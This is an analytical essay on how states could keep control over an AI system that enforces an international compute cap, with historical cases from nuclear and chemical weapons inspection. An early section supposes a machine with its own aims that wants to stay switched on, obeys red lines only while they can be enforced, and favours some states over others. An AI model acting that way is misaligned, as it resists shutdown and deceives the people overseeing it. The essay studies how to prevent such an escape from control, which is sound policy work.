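Outside pressure sometimes brings change to a divided country. Du Plessis and colleagues recount that a democracy movement in the Central African Republic lacked united support, but President Kolingba agreed to free elections in 1992 after pressure from the United States, France and neighbouring countries. The two strongest states in the world have no stronger outsider that could press them to cooperate.

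### A guardian with nothing to lose

Weingast's ruler restrains himself before anyone resists, because he prefers a payoff of 2 to the 0 he would get if resisted. A machine may have no such preference. If it is indifferent to being switched off, the threat won't restrain it.

Whether deterrence helps depends on what has gone wrong. If the machine is making mistakes, deterrence cannot help, and the states need to be able to stop it quickly. A faulty machine that closes three compliant data centres a day will have closed 30 by the end of a ten-day negotiation. If a person or government has captured the machine, they have something to lose, so deterrence works on them as it does on Weingast's ruler.

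A machine with aims of its own is the worst case. It may well prefer to stay switched on so that it can pursue them. It might therefore respect the red lines, but only while the states could enforce them. It might also copy the ruler's strategy of treating one state well while mistreating another.

The restraint therefore has to come from the states' real ability to stop the machine. Locke held that the people may take back power from rulers who break their trust, but they can do so only if they are still strong enough.

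### The window of strength

An enforcer must be strong enough that no state can break the agreement and ignore it, but weak enough that the states together can stop it. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) describes the same problem within a country. Powerful families and factions need a state that can punish defectors among them, but they also have to deter that state from abusing its power. Their main defence is to refuse together, because it is much harder for the state to carry out its threats against everybody than against one defector.

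The men who wrote the US constitution had this problem too. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018) point out in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* that earlier central authorities had relied on voluntary contributions from the states, many of which left the others to pay. The country needed taxes to support an army, but many delegates feared a strong central government after their experience of British rule. They spent much of their debate disagreeing about what a given set of rules would lead to.

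Suppose three states have strengths of 40, 35 and 25. Strength here means whatever would decide a contest with the machine, including control over chips, skill in attacking and defending computer systems, and weapons. Treating these as a single number that can be added across states is a big simplification. An enforcer of strength 50 can overpower any one state, since the strongest has 40. Any two states can stop it, because even the weakest pair has 60. But this also means that any two states that cheat together can defy it.

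Now suppose the enforcer improves by 25% a year while the states stay as they are, and each state independently has an 80% chance of joining an attempt to stop it.

| Year | Enforcer's strength | Who can stop it | Chance that they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Any two states | 90% |
| 1 | 63 | The strongest state with either of the others | 77% |
| 2 | 78 | Only all three together | 51% |
| 3 | 98 | Only all three together | 51% |
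| 4 | 122 | Nobody | 0% |

The enforcer becomes stronger than all three states combined only in the fourth year, but it is already much easier to misuse after two years, when its strength is 78. At that point, anyone who wants to misuse it needs the support of only one state, and any of the three will do. A year earlier, they would have needed the strongest state, because the other two could not stop the enforcer without it.

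Growth of this kind is quite likely. Under a compute cap, states agree to hold back their own AI, while forbidden training gets cheaper every year and hidden projects become easier. The enforcer has to improve to keep up with these projects, and each upgrade looks like maintenance. Even if the states grew 10% stronger each year, the machine would surpass the combined strength of all three in about five and a half years.

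A red line about wrongful closures doesn't cover an upgrade to the machine, because an upgrade harms nobody when it happens. In Weingast's game the groups are warned by the theft itself, but here the states would be warned only after they had lost the power to respond. They would do better to set the red line at a level of machine strength, say 60, and to treat passing it as a breach even if the machine has never made a mistake. They would then have to agree on how to measure that strength, and they might do no better than the American delegates did in agreeing about their constitution.

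*The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) presents a more hopeful model, in which the state and civil society compete continually. If neither dominates, the state becomes more capable than a despotic one. But both sides in the model keep investing, whereas a treaty that limits AI deliberately stops one side from doing so.

### Disarmament and capture

Disarmament can also leave the states unable to stop the enforcer. If the three states cut their forces by 60%, to 16, 14 and 10, they have 40 between them, and an enforcer that stayed at 50 could overpower them all without any improvement. The obvious answer is to shrink the enforcer by the same proportion, to about 20, so that it beats any one state but loses to any two.

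That works only if the states hide nothing. Suppose the strongest state might have a secret reserve of 10. Before disarmament, the enforcer had to be stronger than 50 to control that state and weaker than 60 so that the other two could stop the enforcer. A strength of 55 would do. After disarmament, it has to be stronger than 26 and weaker than 24, which is impossible. The cuts reduce declared forces but not hidden ones, so the deeper they go, the more the agreement depends on inspection.

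Capture is worse still, because a state that captured the machine would presumably fight alongside it. If the strongest state, with 40, captures an enforcer of 50, together they have 90 and the other two states have 60. The other states can defeat any captor only if they are stronger than the captor and the enforcer combined. To control each state, the enforcer must also be stronger than the strongest one. Both conditions can hold only if the strongest state has less than a third of the states' total strength. Among three states the strongest always has at least a third, so no enforcer can meet both. With five states of 20 each, an enforcer of 40 can, since it and its captor would have 60 against the others' 80.

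More members therefore help, if they have some strength of their own. *Guarding the Guardians*, a study of how rulers can commit themselves to the rule of law, gives another reason. In its model, sharing power makes promises credible because more people are then willing to defend the existing order, whoever threatens it. But a treaty can't easily redistribute strength, and the United States alone probably has well over a third of the world's advanced AI computing power.

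### Keeping the window open

A sunset clause ends the machine's authority on a fixed date unless the states renew it. The states then have to agree to continue rather than agree to stop the machine, and everyone could see that a machine still operating after the date was exceeding its authority. The date has to come early. At 25% growth, the enforcer in the example passes 60, the strength of the weakest pair, after about ten months, so a renewal every five years would come too late. Each renewal should also return the machine to its original strength.

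The risk of a sunset clause depends on what happens to the chips when the machine's authority expires. If they then run without any limit, a state that wants to cheat can block renewal and start training the next day. If they stop, as in the design by Petrie and colleagues, which blocks chips that miss an update, a state that can block renewal can threaten to shut down everyone's computing. Requiring two of three states to renew, rather than all three, prevents any one state from blocking renewal alone. Renewal must also require keys that the machine doesn't hold, or the machine can renew its own authority.

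Another remedy is to cap the machine's capability. Limiting the number of chips would not be enough, because if the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the same chips with up-to-date software would do the work of nine times as many after two years. The states would have to freeze the software too, and the enforcer would then fall behind the people trying to evade it. Another overseer would also have to check that the cap held.

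States could instead keep enough national forces to stop the machine. Postlewaite and Schmeidler suggest why they would want to, arguing that people who join a scheme care about how badly off they could be if others don't do their part, as well as about what happens if everything goes to plan. Retained forces limit that worst case. But they are expensive, they can start wars, and some are systems the agreement was meant to restrict. A cheaper version would keep only what is useful against the machine, such as engineers who know its hardware, power stations it can't control, and manual switches.

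Hosting part of the machine in each country would give countries a switch to stop a rogue enforcer, but a country that cheats could also use the switch to escape enforcement. Suppose the enforcer has 50 units of power and the strongest state has 40. If that state hosts 20 of the enforcer's units and unplugs them, the remaining 30 can't control it. To prevent this, each state would have to host less than 10 units, so the machine would need at least six hosts.

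The states could also stop requiring the machine to be stronger than a violator by itself. Suppose it has a strength of only 10, detects and judges breaches, and relies on the other states to help with the penalty. If the strongest state commits a breach, the machine and the second strongest state together have 45 against its 40. If the strongest state captures the machine instead, together they have 50 and the other two states have 60. This small enforcer passes the capture test that the enforcer of 50 failed, even with three states.

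The arrangement also fails when states don't turn up. If each state still turns up with a probability of 80%, a violation by either of the two strongest states goes unpunished one time in five, while the enforcer with a strength of 50 would have stopped it every time. If the strongest state captured the machine, overpowering it would take both of the others, and they would both turn up only 64% of the time. The figure of 80% is probably too generous when the violator is an ally or a large trading partner.

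## Who has guarded the inspectors of past agreements

Governments have eighty years of experience inspecting one another's weapons and deciding whether to act on the findings. No machine has judged their compliance, but human inspectorates have faced many of the difficulties a machine enforcer would face. The designers of these inspectorates tried a last guardian, mutual vetoes, layers of inspectors, and inspection with no common guardian.

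### A guardian without a veto

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting the whole field under an International Atomic Development Authority. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the Authority should own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger the world, license and inspect the rest, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. He expected the line between dangerous and harmless work to move as science advanced, and he thought the Authority could draw it only if it knew more than anyone else. The Authority would therefore have both detected breaches and had a large say in changing the rules.

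Punishment was the contentious part. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted no veto to protect states that broke an agreement on atomic weapons. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he thought that left too little time for debate. People now give the same reason for automatic enforcement.

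Baruch described how the Authority would watch states but not who would watch the Authority. He proposed recruiting its staff internationally and spreading its plants and stockpiles around the world, presumably so that no country could seize them all. He also wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, which would have made it competent but left almost nobody able to check its work.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected the plan on 24 July. According to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account that takes his side, he did so because the Authority would have decided by majority vote without answering to the Security Council, and the United States had the majority. The makeup of the Atomic Energy Commission supports this account. Of its twelve members, Moscow could rely only on itself and Poland. At the end of 1946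 the other ten approved a report based on Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Requiring eleven votes for a penalty would have let those two block it, but that would have restored the veto for the country Washington most wanted to restrain.

The two sides also disagreed about who should take the first risk. Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones once an adequate control system was working. Gromyko proposed instead a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy the stocks, as Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that June. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while only the United States had the bomb, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that others were not arming. The Soviet Union later offered to let the ban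 and the controls begin together, but the offer failed.

A better voting rule probably would not have saved the plan. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded Baruch in public called the veto clause "unrealistic" in private, and The Spectator (1946) observed that the plan implied an authority to which every state must surrender sovereign rights. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The episode is therefore weak evidence that rivals can never accept a last guardian, though it suggests that they will consider who controls its votes before they consider its merits.

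### Three vetoes

Fourteen years later, in 1960, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite design. UN troops were in the Congo, newly independent from Belgium, and Nikita Khrushchev thought that Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, was using them to help the West. In the United Nations (1960) record of the General Assembly for 23 September, Khrushchev complained that one man directed the UN's staff and alone interpreted and carried out the decisions of the Security Council and the Assembly. He wanted to replace him with three people, representing the Western military blocs, the socialist states and the neutral countries. The proposal became known as the troika, after a Russian sled drawn by three horses. Time's *The Three Horses* pointed out the drawback that the three had to be unanimous.

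The Soviet Union took the same idea to the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban. It had already agreed that a single impartial Administrator would run the control system, but on 21 March 1961 its negotiator asked instead for a council of three that could act only if all three agreed. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, called this in effect a nullification of independent inspection, in a memorandum included in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. If instruments had picked up a suspicious tremor in Siberia, inspectors could not have gone there unless the Soviet member consented.

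Moscow justified the troika as a way to stop either side gaining an advantage, according to *Meeting On Germany Sought By Russia*, a newspaper report of June 1961. When Khrushchev met Kennedy in Vienna that month, he said that no one was neutral and that control was a form of espionage, by Kennedy's account in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In May he had told the American ambassador that control posts would be "merely spying organizations", according to the State Department's *Telegram 2888 from Moscow, May 24*, though he would accept any controls once there was general disarmament. His argument, in his speech to the Assembly, was that while both sides keep their weapons, inspection lets each learn how many the other has, how good they are and where they are, so an aggressor can build up a superior force and choose when to attack.

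That is a serious argument against inspecting weapons that nobody has agreed to give up, but it gives little support to the troika, which would have allowed inspections and then let the suspected country veto them. The neutral countries mostly disliked the plan, even though it gave them a seat. According to Time, they had seen enough Soviet vetoes to know that another could paralyse the bodies they relied on. Kennedy told the Assembly in September 1961 that even the three horses of the troika had only one driver, according to the Miller Center's text of the speech.

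Hammarskjöld had died in a plane crash a week earlier. Within two weeks the Soviet Union dropped its demand for three vetoes and accepted a single chief, according to *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped* (1961), a newspaper report from New York. It still wanted him to seek agreement with three deputies on major questions. Time reported that the Americans suspected a hidden veto and offered five assistants whom he would not have to consult. The powers let the new chief, U Thant of Burma, decide for himself.

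The permanent members of the Security Council kept their power to veto the choice of a Secretary-General, so each rival could reject a candidate it distrusted but could not block what he did afterwards. This is a sensible compromise for a machine enforcer too. Each power could refuse a model before it was installed but could not overturn its rulings. One drawback is that candidates whom nobody objects to may be timid. Another is that a Secretary-General who wants a second term needs the same states to approve him again.

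The test ban ended up with no inspectorate, so nobody had to guard one. In June 1961, Thompson's *Memorandum From the Ambassador to the Soviet Union* had mentioned a slight chance that Moscow would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under the sea. The 1963 treaty banned tests there and in outer space, and each side could detect such tests with its own instruments from outside the other's territory. The drawback was that both countries went on testing underground for decades.

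### Inspectors who inspect inspectors

Western Europe had its own nuclear inspectors by the end of the 1950s. They worked for Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which six countries founded by a 1957 treaty, and answered to its Commission. At first no outside body checked them. In November 1968 a ship left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate. The uranium never arrived and probably went to Israel. Euratom learned of the loss, but the public did not hear of it until 1977.

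The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, had to decide whether Euratom's inspections would be enough for states such as West Germany and Italy. The Soviet Union regarded that as allies inspecting themselves, while the European governments did not want a second set of inspectors in their plants. As a compromise, Euratom kept its inspectors, and under a 1973 agreement the International Atomic Energy Agency, which belongs to the whole UN system, checks their findings. The Agency's standard agreement with states requires it to make independent measurements as well as read the states' own.

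Having two inspectorates in the same plant was expensive, so in 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed to share equipment and divide the routine work under the motto "one job, one person". Each would still draw its own conclusions. This was reasonable, since Euratom's inspectors were competent and hardly anyone suspected a country like Belgium of building a bomb. But a fault in a shared camera would mislead both inspectorates, so the arrangement saved money partly by making them less independent of each other.

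A worse gap in the Agency's work came to light in 1991. Its inspectors had visited Iraq's main nuclear site regularly during the 1980s and accounted for the material that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a bomb in other buildings, some in the same complex. Another layer of inspectors who checked the same declarations would have missed it too. In response, the Agency approved a new protocol in 1997 that gives it more information and access to places where states have declared no nuclear material, but only in states that accept the protocol.

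Argentina and Brazil combined layers of oversight with mutual checks. Both had enriched uranium in secret, and each suspected the other. In the late 1980s their presidents gave each other tours of the enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two governments founded ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Two commissioners from each country direct the agency, so neither country can outvote the other.

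The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil gives inspectors from ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection body, a motive to look hard, but not to expose something that both governments want to hide from everyone else. An agreement that the two countries and ABACC signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1991 lets international inspectors check as well. These inspectors can guard against collusion between the two governments, which no voting rule between two states can do, but they depend on the cooperation of those they check. In 2004, Brazil put up panels to hide the centrifuges in a new enrichment plant, saying that it had to protect its technology. The IAEA settled for seeing the surrounding equipment and checking the uranium that went in and out.

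No one has found Argentina or Brazil diverting nuclear material since they founded ABACC. It is hard to tell how much credit ABACC deserves, because both countries had already returned to civilian rule and were losing interest in nuclear weapons. It may have worked mainly by giving two governments that no longer wanted an arms race a way to prove that to each other.

### Two states and nobody else

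Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, the two countries inspected each other instead of creating an inspectorate. The treaty limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 short-notice inspections a year on the other's territory. Each also told the other when it moved or converted a missile. Inspectors could ask to see how many warheads a particular missile carried, though the host could cover the objects they counted. Each country did much of the remaining monitoring by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

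Inspectors were easy to guard under reciprocal inspection. Russia accepted that American inspectors worked for the American government, so it didn't need to believe they were neutral. It sent escorts with them and controlled what they saw. An inspector who lied about Russia could persuade only his own government, which had no reason to want a false report. Khrushchev's objection that no one is neutral therefore doesn't count against reciprocal inspection, which assumes that inspectors aren't neutral.

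The treaty's weakness was that nobody could settle a dispute. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission consisted of the two parties and could act only if both agreed. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm how the United States had converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they no longer counted under the limits. The United States rejected the complaint, and the dispute remained unresolved.

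The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023. The next month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government said it would keep to the limits. Washington then withheld data of its own. American officials could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside each missile, so they could only estimate whether Russia was still within the warhead limit. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

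Reciprocal inspection worked for nine years between two countries that distrusted each other, which is a good record. It ended because of a war unrelated to warhead counts. Any state could leave a similar compute cap just as easily, and its rival could punish it only by leaving too.

### Spies among the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent it staff, and its executive chairman reported to the Council. Some staff had backgrounds that were both useful and awkward. Scott Ritter, one of its leading inspectors, said in a Yale oral history interview (Sutterlin, 1998) that he had joined in September 1991, just after leaving active service as a US Marine intelligence officer.

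Iraq moved its forbidden material around to hide it from inspectors, so UNSCOM wanted to listen to the units moving it. Time reported that Ritter persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide scanners, which inspectors carried in backpacks. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then ran UNSCOM, approved the missions in 1996. Early the next year, he told members of the Security Council that the eavesdropping might also pick up information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein, according to The Washington Post (1999).

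The overseers knew about this operation but still lost control of it. UNSCOM could collect the signals but needed governments to decipher them. The United States gave Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts that bore on disarmament and kept the rest, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* and its companion article recount. American officials blamed Iraq, because the same organisations guarded its illicit weapons and its ruler.

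Barton Gellman, a Washington Post reporter, revealed in March 1999 that American intelligence had also used UNSCOM's remote camera system for its own eavesdropping. The Arms Control Association notes that the purpose was to gather information unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly on the report. Butler, Ekeus and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, all denied knowing about the eavesdropping.

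People still disagree about what the United States did with the material. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported the official position that the intelligence was a byproduct of inspection. An official told CBS News that nothing gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to change the regime. William Arkin, a military analyst whom Annan's office hired in 1998 to look into the allegations, concluded otherwise. In a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel, he describes UNSCOM programmes designed to support Saddam's overthrow. The official's denial covers only what UNSCOM gathered for its own work, so it could be true without applying to the camera operation.

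UNSCOM was compromised without anyone bribing its chairman. It depended on a few governments for equipment, translators and code-breakers, and one of them, the United States, put its own device inside the equipment. The chairman could not see the device, and the United States was a permanent member of the Security Council, which oversaw him. Journalists exposed the operation. Khrushchev's 1961 claim that control is espionage was too sweeping, but by 1999 Iraq could cite an example. Iraq had already shut the inspectors out after American and British air strikes in December 1998, and the Council was badly divided by the time Butler left in mid-1999 (Scoblic, 1999, *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*).

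The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission. Its inspectors were UN employees, whom the Charter forbids to take instructions from governments, and its money came from Iraqi oil sales instead of voluntary contributions. Hans Blix, who had run the International Atomic Energy Agency, headed it with advice from a college of commissioners. He insisted that intelligence should flow one way, from governments to inspectors.

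The redesign worked as intended. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and had many of them destroyed, but found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Blix asked for a few more months. The United States and Britain, with a few allies, invaded instead, and the American search afterwards found no stockpiles either. UNMOVIC had remained independent and had been roughly right, but nothing in its design could make the United States, the Council's strongest member, wait for its findings.

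A machine enforcer would depend on its suppliers at least as much as UNSCOM did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss having a "mutually trusted AI system" carry out evaluations, and a data centre that all parties trust, where a verifier could re-run part of a state's declared work. They call such infrastructure "a tall order". UNSCOM's cameras suggest that a state supplying the servers could copy whatever passed through them. Checking the enforcer's verdicts would not reveal the theft, because they would still be correct.

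### Who reviews the Security Council

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC answered to the Security Council, and the International Atomic Energy Agency refers serious breaches to the Council. The UN Charter gives no court the task of reviewing the Council's decisions. Two disputes have tested whether a court could review them anyway.

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand over two suspects. Libya replied that a 1971 aviation treaty allowed it to try them at home, and in March 1992 it asked the International Court of Justice to stop the two countries from coercing it. Three days after the hearings ended, the Security Council ordered Libya to comply or face sanctions. Britain and the United States voted for the order. The Court then refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5. It reasoned that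 it had to treat the Council's order as binding for the time being, and that duties under the UN Charter override those under other treaties.

Two parties to a case helped to change the law while the judges were considering it, which is close to what Montesquieu feared from a judge who can also make law. In 1998 the Court decided that it could hear Libya's main claim after all, but it never ruled on the claim. Libya let the suspects stand trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands, paid compensation to the families, and in 2003 agreed with the other two countries to withdraw the case. So nobody knows whether the Court would have been willing to find a Council decision unlawful.

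Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, got further. In October 2001 a committee of the Security Council listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets, as it was bound to do. He had seen no evidence and had no hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The judges reviewed only the European regulation that put the Security Council's decision into effect, which they found violated his rights, and claimed no power over the Council itself. The Union listed him again with a short statement of reasons, and he won again in 2010 and, on appeal, in 2013.

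The Council responded in 2009 by appointing an ombudsperson to examine requests from people on the list. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member sends the matter to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012.

A court below the Council, not a guardian above it, gave the Council a reason to improve its procedure. The court refused to carry out an order that was useless in Europe without European cooperation. Like Hart's officials, the European judges could refuse only because somebody had to carry out the order, whereas an enforcer that acts through chips does not need anyone to do so.

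The remedy has limits even when the guardians are people. Few courts have the European Union's economic weight behind them, and the ombudsperson deals only with names on one list. A state under sanctions has no ombudsperson to appeal to.

### The Agency and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency's dispute with Iran has involved most of these problems. On 12 June 2025 its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran accused the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of bias and said his reporting had given the attackers a pretext. Grossi said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

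The charge of bias is partly about evidence. The finding rested on an old question of why inspectors had found uranium particles at places where Iran had never declared nuclear material. Some of the leads came from documents that agents of Israel, Iran's enemy, had stolen in Tehran in 2018. An honest inspectorate should check a tip from an interested party for itself, and the Agency did so by taking its own samples in 2019 and 2020. Iran did not explain the results to the Agency's satisfaction.

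Software has also come under suspicion. In 2018 the Agency finished modernising its safeguards computing under the name MOSAIC, to help staff store, search and analyse what they collect. Bloomberg reported that year that the Agency also used a product of Palantir, an American data company with roots in intelligence work. After the attacks in 2025, people claimed online that an algorithm had produced the case against Iran. In its reports to its Board, the Agency attributes the finding to samples, visits and unanswered questions, and the reports contain no verdict by a program. Software may still have influenced which sites analysts looked at. Anyone can raise this suspicion, but the Agency has difficulty answering it because it can't open its files to everyone without exposing the secrets of the states it inspects. If a machine did the judging, the same suspicion would arise in every case.

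Access has been the larger problem. Inspectors returned to several undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again. By November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the war began, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran won't let them into the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and Iran's conditions are met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

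Nobody outside Iran can confirm where its most sensitive material is. The Agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The Agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Libnanews rightly warns that a failure to verify doesn't show that Iran diverted material, though it doesn't show compliance either.

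In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the resolution, according to Mejor Informado's *Grossi reclamó a Irán acceso a sus plantas nucleares*. One of the four had bombed the sites that Iran was now failing to open, so Iran has good grounds for saying that its accusers are not impartial. The Agency has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. The finding is not wrong for these reasons, since Iran does owe the Agency information about its uranium, wherever it is. But Iran is less likely to accept a finding from accusers it has reason to consider biased.

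Iran's critics and its friends both have vetoes on the Security Council. The 2015 nuclear agreement got round this by making the old UN sanctions return automatically if a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any critic with a veto could block that vote, so Iran's friends could not protect it with theirs. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back that September. This was the punishment without a veto that Baruch had wanted, though only for one country and a limited time. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and no one could make them enforce the sanctions.

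### When the policed choose their overseers

The officials in Hurwicz's examples answer to voters, whereas international inspectors answer to governments, which they are also supposed to check. The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and the treaty does not oblige them to accept the inspections that its other members must accept. Weingast's two groups share an interest in restraining the ruler, but some of the inspectors' overseers want weaker inspectors because they are inspected themselves.

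Governments can exclude inspectors without breaking any rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement lets a state object to individual inspectors, which protects it against spies. In September 2023 Iran used that right to exclude several of the Agency's most experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, protested but had to manage without them.

Member states can remove the head of an inspectorate. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and stockpiles. He was trying to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was considering war. The United States accused him of mismanagement and called a special meeting of the member states, which dismissed him in April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with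 43 abstentions. Whether Iraq was the real reason remains in dispute.

Bustani complained to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases from many international bodies. In July 2003 it found his dismissal unlawful, because the head of such an organisation can't be independent if its members may remove him whenever they like, and it awarded him compensation. A labour court not designed for arms control had thus acted as an overseer of the member states. By the time of the ruling, his former organisation had had a new director for a year, and the war in Iraq had begun.
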